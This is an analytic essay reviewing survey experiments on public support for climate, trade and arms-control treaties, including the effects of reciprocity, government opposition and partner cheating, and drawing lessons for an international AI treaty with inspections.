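Chinese respondents may have already assumed the US would sign, so they learned nothing new from the confirmation. Or they may have seen an American signature as the least the US owed, rather than a favour to return, because in 2012 the US emitted about 20 tons of greenhouse gases per person and China about eight. An AI treaty could raise a similar complaint about fairness if it preserved an American lead.

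Bernauer and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in China, where between 50% and 65% of the people they surveyed wanted the country to cut its carbon dioxide emissions regardless of what other countries did. They tried eight arguments on different groups, including that China produced only 29% of emissions and couldn't solve the problem alone, but none had a statistically significant effect. In a separate experiment, people read that the US, the EU or India had promised cuts that most experts considered either fair or unfair. Even the unfair pledges tended to raise support for Chinese climate policy, although most of these effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

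The two studies asked different things of different people:

| | Stroik and colleagues | Bernauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Signing a climate treaty | Cutting China's own emissions |
| What they learned about others | The US would sign, or would not | Others had pledged cuts that were fair, or unfair |
| Chinese sample | College students and other adults | Mostly young people with a university education |
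| Publication | 2019 | 2016 |

The wording probably explains most of the disagreement. A person can want China to burn less coal whatever happens, since that also cleans the air in Chinese cities, and still think China would be foolish to sign a treaty the US has rejected. Bernauer and colleagues' "unfair" version also described a country that had promised to cut emissions, though not by enough, which is much less discouraging than a refusal to sign.

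The two results are also numerically compatible. If 60% of people support action unconditionally and another 20% support it only if the US takes part, an American refusal lowers support from 80% to 60%. Stroik and colleagues would detect that drop, and Bernauer and colleagues would still find that most people support acting alone.

The groups in the Chinese survey were also small. Bernauer and colleagues divided 1,032 people among nine groups in the experiment with arguments, or about 115 in each, so they could reliably detect a difference in support between two groups only if it was about 18 points or more. In Bernauer's earlier work with Gampfer, a similar argument had lowered American support by 12 points, an effect the Chinese survey could easily have missed. The researchers also suspected that many people's support in their sample was already too strong to change much.

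The publication dates explain less of the difference in answers than they might seem to. Between the two publications, in 2017, President Trump announced that the US would leave the Paris climate agreement, which could have made an American refusal easier to imagine. But Stroik and colleagues used emissions data from 2012, so they may have interviewed people long before 2019.

For an AI treaty, Stroik and colleagues' result deserves more weight, because it concerns a rival's refusal to accept the same commitment.

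### How Chinese people react to American protectionism

Chinese respondents in Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer's experiment hardly reacted to other countries' coal use. On trade they reacted strongly to American behaviour. Steinberg and Tan ran three experiments in China during the trade war that began in 2018, each with around 3,000 people. They asked everyone whether China should raise or lower its trade barriers, on a scale from 0 (raise a lot) to 10 (lower a lot), after reminding a random group that the US had raised its own. The reminder increased the share who wanted higher Chinese barriers every time:

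| Survey | Without the reminder | With the reminder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 13% | 26% | +13 points |
| July–August 2019 | 53% | 68% | +15 points |
| April–May 2021 | 52% | 70% | +18 points |

The largest change came between the first two surveys, when support for higher barriers rose from 13% to 53% among people who got no reminder. The US had sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods in May 2019. Each survey had different respondents, but differences in traits such as age and education did not explain the change.

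State propaganda is another possible explanation. Coverage of the trade war in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, varied a lot between the three surveys, yet the reminder had a similar effect each time. In two of the surveys, among people who got no reminder, those who followed the news more were also more supportive of open trade. Steinberg and Tan conclude that propaganda may have contributed to the effect but can't fully explain it. In an experiment in Argentina, where the Chinese government doesn't control the media, news of US tariffs also lowered support for freer trade, by 7.6 points.

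Steinberg and Tan asked whether people were retaliating against the US (direct reciprocity) or turning against open trade in general (generalised reciprocity). If an American refusal to limit AI provoked direct reciprocity, Chinese people might reject a deal with the US but still accept one with Europe. Generalised reciprocity would make them less willing to limit AI with any country.

To separate retaliation from a general turn away from openness, the 2021 survey also asked about trade with the US specifically. The reminder lowered support for trade with the US by 0.17 points on the 11-point scale. Each point of support for trade with the US was associated with 0.45 points of support for open trade overall. Retaliation therefore accounts for about 0.17 × 0.45 = 0.08 points of the total drop of 0.90, or 9%. Steinberg and Tan interpret the remaining 0.82 as a sign of a general turn away from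 openness.

The 9% may well be too low. Support for trade with the US averaged only 2.6 out of 10 without any reminder, so many people already wanted to retaliate and their support had little room to fall. The order of the questions could also have reduced the estimate. Steinberg and Tan calculate from other research that, with a different order, retaliation might account for up to 40% of the effect. The remainder also includes everything the survey didn't measure, such as a fear that trade leaves China vulnerable.

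In two further experiments on topics closer to AI, people who read about US restrictions on high-technology products became much less willing to support technology cooperation with foreign firms. This is a particular problem for questions about penalties, because Chinese respondents might see export controls on AI chips as a continuation of American trade policy rather than a fair punishment for cheating. A pollster in China should compare export controls with a penalty the US hasn't already used, to see whether people object to punishment in general or only to export controls.

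### Each public trusts its own government most

In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (2026), the political scientist Xiaojun Li ran parallel surveys in the US and China on trust in the organisations that might govern AI. People in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between.

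Chinese respondents may overstate their trust in Beijing, so this result needs some care. They don't have the same reason to hide trust in Washington, though anti-American feeling might make it awkward to admit. The American result is a ranking, so Americans may trust their own government more than the alternatives without trusting it very much.

If both publics believe that the other government would cheat and their own would not, each will see inspections abroad as essential and inspections at home as pointless. A treaty that requires both could still be acceptable, but each government would have to persuade its people that it can send inspectors abroad only if it admits foreign ones. Each public's low trust in the rival also suggests having a third party carry out the inspections. Both publics trusted the European Union more than the rival, but Li asked about trust in governing AI generally,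 not about inspecting data centres.

Li also found that people who support international cooperation and think AI benefits society trust most of these organisations more, including the rival government. Li suggests that messages about shared benefits might help, although a correlation can't show that they would. Such messages could also weaken the case for a limit. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who saw less risk in AI had a weaker preference for safety over innovation. The people most willing to trust the rival may therefore also be the least interested in restricting AI.

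## Does the answer survive counterarguments, political opposition and a partner's default?

Most people in these surveys answered without first hearing arguments against the treaty, seeing their own government campaign against it or learning that the other country had broken it. An AI treaty would face hostile arguments before ratification, probably some from the government itself, and the other country could violate it afterwards. Researchers have tested how respondents react to each of these situations, though mostly on weapons, climate and trade.

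### After hearing the objections

The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) at the University of Maryland asks respondents to read a briefing, judge strongly worded arguments for and against a proposal, and then make a recommendation. Experts from each side review the text beforehand, partly to make sure it contains their best arguments.

In July and August 2025, PPC took 1,202 US adults through this process for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce the ban. The arguments against the treaty convinced 60% to 64% of them, and the arguments in favour convinced 74% to 81%. One argument against it was that if the US constrained itself and its allies, enemies that used such weapons anyway could gain an advantage. In the end, 74% wanted the US to work for the treaty (PPC, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating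 Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

If at least 60% found the argument about enemies convincing and 74% favoured the treaty, at least 34% must have done both. So more than half of the people who found this objection convincing supported the treaty anyway.

This makes the 74% stronger evidence than the same figure from a plain poll. Some supporters in a plain poll have never considered that an enemy might ignore the ban, and they may change their minds when an opponent mentions it. PPC's respondents had already heard that argument in a form its advocates could improve, so the people most easily swayed by it were probably not among the 74%. But the respondents also heard arguments for the ban, which voters in a real campaign may not hear.

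Support has fallen 7 points since February 2024, when PPC found 81% in favor of a similar treaty. Sampling error alone would not explain the drop, but the earlier survey covered 3,610 registered voters instead of all adults and used a different panel supplier. Support for domestic rules barely changed, moving from 81% to 79% for mandatory testing of AI that makes important decisions and from 77% to 78% for government audits. If the new sample were simply less keen on regulation, these figures should have fallen about as much as support for the treaty, so something specific to the treaty seems to have changed, perhaps the wording or people's view of the world. Support for the treaty fell by 8 points among Democrats and only 2 among Republicans.

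The survey does not show how much enforcement contributed to support. In the 2024 version, according to the Program for Public Consultation, member countries would have to disclose how they used AI in weapons and let a UN agency inspect them, and countries outside the treaty would come under pressure to ban the weapons too. Every respondent judged these provisions together, never the ban without an agency, so the 74% is compatible with enforcement being essential to most supporters or irrelevant to all of them. Respondents also read that the treaty was modelled on earlier ones for nuclear and "biochemical" weapons, which may have made them too confident about inspection, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

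PPC also doesn't report what people thought before they read the arguments, so nobody can tell whether reading them raised or lowered support. To isolate the effect of enforcement, PPC could leave the agency out of the proposal for a random half of the sample and keep everything else the same. With about 600 people in each half, it could reliably detect a difference of 7 points or more, before allowing for weighting.

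The 2024 survey included another treaty, on large-scale AI systems, that is closer to the limits in most AI treaty proposals. Member countries would agree on rules to ensure that operators could always shut the systems down and that hackers couldn't easily misuse them. An international agency would inspect member countries' projects. The briefing said that some experts feared losing control of AI and that others thought these fears unrealistic. After judging an argument on each side, 77% of respondents wanted the US to work for the treaty, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

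That is impressive support for an agency with intrusive powers. However, these rules would let development continue, so the result is weak evidence of how people would view a ban on training larger systems. A proposal to "actively work with other nations to create" a treaty is also easy to support, because the US could still walk away if the terms were bad or China refused to sign.

The same caution applies to the ban on autonomous weapons. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, more than a hundred countries support one, but the US, Russia, the UK, India, South Korea and Israel do not. Respondents who assumed the major military powers would join were judging a very different treaty from the one that might be available.

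The results seem to hold outside a national sample. The Program for Public Consultation has since tested proposals, including the weapons ban and regulation of large-scale AI, in politically competitive states and districts. Its *Common Ground 2026* reports that in nearly all of these places, every proposal had two-thirds support among both Democrats and Republicans.

### When the government opposes the treaty

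A president who opposes a treaty can repeat one objection for months, and supporters may not get equal time. The best evidence on how this affects public support comes from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt in 2017. It bans members from possessing nuclear weapons, helping others build them or threatening to use them. No country with nuclear weapons voted for it, and the US government has tried to discredit it.

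In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested the US government's arguments against the nuclear ban treaty on 1,219 Americans. A control group read no criticism of the treaty. Three groups each read a different official argument against it, and another read a "group cue" saying that people like them opposed it. Everyone then said whether the US should join.

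In *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reran the analysis from the original data and found no errors that would change the conclusions. They report the effects below. The approximate levels of support assume equal numbers of men and women in the control group, where 58% of men and 72% of women supported joining.

| What people read | Effect on support | Approximate support |
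|---|---|---|
| No criticism | Baseline | 65% |
| The government says the treaty undermines an older agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons | −8 points | 57% |
| People like you oppose the treaty | −10 points | 55% |
| The government says the US needs nuclear weapons for protection against other nuclear powers | −17 points | 48% |
| The government says the treaty is weakly verified and enforced | −19 points | 46% |

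Each effect has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the exact ranking is uncertain and the smallest effect may not differ from zero. But the arguments about security and weak enforcement clearly reduced support for the treaty, and either could have left it without a majority.

The 19-point drop is some of the most direct evidence that verification and enforcement matter to Americans, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The argument combined the two conditions and also said that the US government opposed the treaty. The argument about the older agreement, which also came from the government, lowered support by only 8 points. If those 8 points are the effect of official opposition with a weak argument, the content of the enforcement argument accounts for roughly the other 11, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

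Democrats were most persuaded by the argument about weak enforcement, and Republicans by the security argument. A Republican administration was in office during the August 2019 survey, so Democrats whose views shifted were probably not just following their own party's leaders. This also suggests that the argument's content mattered.

Daarstad and colleagues also found that the security argument lowered women's support by 28 points and men's by 8, while the argument about weak enforcement had similar effects on both (22 and 17 points). They report that men's support rose by 3 points when they read that the treaty would undermine the older agreement, but this group had little more than a hundred men, so the increase is probably noise. Even the large difference on security needs to be replicated, because the original researchers hadn't planned to compare men and women.

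None of the messages had much effect on people's underlying opposition to nuclear weapons. Similarly, a government that wanted to defeat an AI treaty might only have to argue that the treaty can't be checked. It wouldn't need to persuade anyone that advanced AI is safe, because people could reject the treaty while still fearing AI.

After a 19-point loss, a treaty that started with 77% support, as PPC's agency for large-scale AI did, would keep its majority, but one that started at 60% would not. The comparison is rough because PPC's 77% already includes people's reactions to a counterargument, and the nuclear experiment included no reply from the treaty's supporters. A campaign with prominent people on both sides would probably reduce support less than the government's arguments did alone. However, respondents read each message only once, and repetition could increase the loss.

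Official criticism doesn't always reduce support. The same researchers ran a parallel experiment with 1,333 people in Japan, whose government also rejects the treaty. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports that 75% of those who read no criticism wanted Japan to join, and that support in the other groups was between 72% and 75%, whichever message they read. One group read that 74% of people who had given similar answers to other questions opposed the treaty. The researchers had invented that figure, and told participants so afterwards. With about 270 people in each group, the survey could have missed a drop of 5 points, but it would almost certainly have detected one of 19.

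Baron and colleagues attribute the strength of Japanese opinion to the two atomic bombs dropped on the country. Few Americans are that attached to the issue or know much about it. The strength of public opinion on AI in 2026 may be somewhere in between, because many people now use AI and have heard warnings about it, but hardly anyone has an opinion on how to inspect a data centre.

Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf offer a broader explanation in *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025). Arms control is so technical that people rely on simple ways of framing a treaty, which politicians and experts can supply, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *New article on public support for arms control*. In an earlier survey of 5,002 people in the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland, respondents in every country said they knew rather little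 about nuclear arms control (Peace Research Center Prague, *New Report*, 2024). If the framing explanation is right, a poll taken before leaders have chosen sides measures opinion that those leaders can still shape.

The American experiment is also seven years old. Herzog and colleagues themselves wondered in *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023) whether the effects would be different after Russia's nuclear threats during its invasion of Ukraine.

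### When a partner breaks its side

A ratified treaty can still lose support if a partner cheats. In Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer's climate experiment, news of rising coal use abroad only modestly reduced support for the most popular agreement, which seems reassuring.

The experiment did not test a broken Paris commitment, because Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed people in November and December 2016, just as the agreement was coming into force and before any country had had time to miss a target. They used real figures on coal consumption over the preceding years. Some people saw their own country's figures beside those of the rival (China or the US), the UK or unnamed other countries. Others saw only their own country's figures, and a control group saw none. A rise in a partner's coal use is bad news, but few people would see it as a betrayal.

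Americans seem to have responded to the bad news by wanting firmer terms rather than giving up on cooperation. They became less supportive of agreements without a strong legal basis, and those who learned about China's rising coal use became more supportive of formal agreements. They were also less sensitive to cost when other countries' coal use was rising than when it was falling.

Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer suggested that people are coming to see cutting emissions as the right thing to do whether or not others do it. They did not expect the same in trade and security, where reciprocity still matters.

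Experiments on a US–China trade war provide evidence from one of those areas. In April and May 2023, 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese citizens read about a future trade war that was costly to both countries. In half the versions, the respondent's own country took the first conciliatory step by removing tariffs on $100 billion worth of the other's goods. The rival then removed tariffs on more, the same amount or half as much, or did nothing. The table shows how many people approved of the way their own country had handled the situation:

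| Rival's response to a $100 billion step | Americans who approved | Chinese who approved |
|---|---|---|
| Removes tariffs on $150 billion of goods | 77% | 76% |
| Removes tariffs on $100 billion of goods | 79% | 76% |
| Removes tariffs on $50 billion of goods | 63% | 67% |
| Removes no tariffs | 60% | 63% |

The government lost 19 points of approval in the US and 13 in China when its rival gave nothing back. It lost almost as much when the rival gave back half, and gained nothing extra when the rival gave back more than the original step. People seem to have cared about whether the rival matched their country's step, but paid little attention to the size of any shortfall. If that carries over to AI, a government might get little credit for getting a rival to shut down half of its forbidden projects.

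Even so, most people in both countries approved of their government's gesture when the rival ignored it. The results were also somewhat encouraging in the other half of the experiment, where the rival moved first. When China took the first step, 72% of Americans approved if the US matched it and only 45% if the US did nothing. In China, 77% approved of matching an American step and 70% of ignoring it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

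These results probably understate the harm a rival's default would do under an AI treaty. Removing a tariff helps consumers at home, and a government can put it back within weeks. The rival had also made no promise, so its failure to respond was ungenerous but not dishonest. Respondents were judging a concession their government had already made, which is easier to approve than making another one to the same rival.

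There is little evidence from actual security treaties. The US left the INF Treaty, a 1987 ban on intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, after accusing Russia of violating it. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 74% of Democrats and 56% of independents opposed leaving. This suggests that an accusation of cheating doesn't automatically end support for a treaty. But many of these opponents may have doubted the accusation or never heard of it, and the Democrats may have been reacting to Trump.

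A secret AI project might provoke a harsher reaction than a missed emissions target because it is less likely to be an accident and because hiding it shows that the government knew it was breaking the rule. A missed target usually appears in published statistics, often with an explanation.

Discovering a violation late can also do more damage under an AI treaty than under a climate treaty. If a country emits a few million tonnes too much carbon dioxide this year, it can cut more next year, and nobody else loses much in the meantime. But a country that finishes training a forbidden AI system keeps it, and may be able to copy it to other data centres before anyone objects. If the system is powerful, the treaty could already have failed by the time the violation is discovered. Wasil and colleagues ask AI verification to provide early warning, which is also the standard that the American arms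 negotiator Paul Nitze set for arms control treaties, according to Carnegie Endowment (2020).

The public might not agree that a violation had happened. Emissions figures are fairly easy to compare with a target, but evidence of a hidden AI project might come from intelligence agencies that can't publish their sources. Reiter and Greenhill (2024), in *Manipulating Public Beliefs about Alliance Compliance*, argue from experiments with American adults that leaders can influence whether people see an action as a treaty violation, because treaty language is often vague. They studied alliances, but a rule on "large-scale AI projects" would be just as open to interpretation by leaders.

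A government accused of breaking an AI treaty would also defend itself publicly. In experiments on alleged military aggression and human rights abuses, Americans were less willing to punish a foreign government when it denied the accusation or claimed extenuating circumstances. A rebuttal from an international organisation countered the denials but only partly offset the excuses. A respected treaty inspectorate might therefore be fairly effective against a government's denial that it has a prohibited data centre, but less effective against a claim that the centre was built for medical research.

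Researchers could test this by describing an AI treaty that had worked for two years, then randomly varying what went wrong. In one version, China exceeds the limit slightly and reports it. In another, inspectors find a hidden Chinese training run before it ends, and in a third they find it only after it ends. Respondents would choose between staying in the treaty, staying and punishing China, suspending American compliance until China stops, and leaving. A single question about continued support would not distinguish people who want a penalty from people who want the race to resume.

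### A threshold or a reason for refusing

When someone says "I'd support this treaty if China could be trusted to keep it," supporters of the treaty tend to take this as a condition that negotiators can meet with good inspections. A sceptic may take it as a respectable way of refusing, since most people find it more comfortable to support a treaty that will never exist than to say they oppose controlling a dangerous technology.

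Both readings fit most of the evidence. When asked about the nuclear ban treaty, Dutch people most often preferred that the Netherlands join when the nuclear-armed states do. That could be a sincere insistence on reciprocity, or a safe answer from people who know those states won't join soon. Some opponents of the 1982 nuclear freeze endorsed verification in principle but called it unworkable. In the September 2026 dispute over slowing AI, Amodei warned about Chinese competition and slowed down anyway, while Trump used that competition as an argument against slowing.

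The American nuclear experiment slightly supports the threshold reading. People who read that the treaty was weakly enforced remained as opposed to nuclear weapons as before, as we would expect if they still wanted disarmament but had lost confidence in the treaty as a way to achieve it. But the experiment gave them that objection, and people can adopt a condition because a politician has just raised it. About 65% of people who hadn't read the objection supported joining, so most of them had either assumed that the treaty was enforceable or hadn't thought about enforcement.

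The way to tell a threshold from a reason for refusing is to meet the condition, credibly, and see whether support moves. A pollster would first ask about an AI treaty and have everyone who opposes it give their main reason. Suppose 400 people say that China would cheat. The survey would then ask all 400 about the treaty again, but a random half would first read something like this:

"Suppose inspectors from neutral countries had permanent access to every large data centre in China. After two years, the inspectors and American intelligence agencies both reported that China was keeping to the limit."

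The other half would get the question again with no new information, because some people change their answer whenever a pollster asks twice. Two possible results would mean very different things:

| Share who switch to support | Condition met | Asked again only | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large response | 55% | 5% | Cheating was a real threshold for about half of these opponents |
| Small response | 10% | 5% | Most have another reason for refusing, or don't believe the assurance |

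The last row shows why the condition has to be met credibly. Some people may distrust the Chinese government so much that they would not believe any report of its compliance. The pollster should therefore ask how likely people think it is that China is still cheating. If the assurance hardly changed that belief, the test has failed and shows nothing about their motives. If it did and they still refused, cheating was probably not their main concern. (Comparing only the people who believed the assurance would be tempting but misleading, since they may have been friendlier to the treaty from the start.)

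People who raise a new objection may still be sincere. Someone may require both inspectors and a penalty but mention only the inspectors because the pollster asked for one reason. A larger survey could add a group that reads about a treaty in which China has accepted the same limit, inspectors can verify it, and violators face a penalty the respondent thinks adequate. Opponents who change their minds only in that group need several conditions met. Those who still oppose the treaty probably object to the limit itself or to any agreement with China, and stronger inspections would not persuade them.
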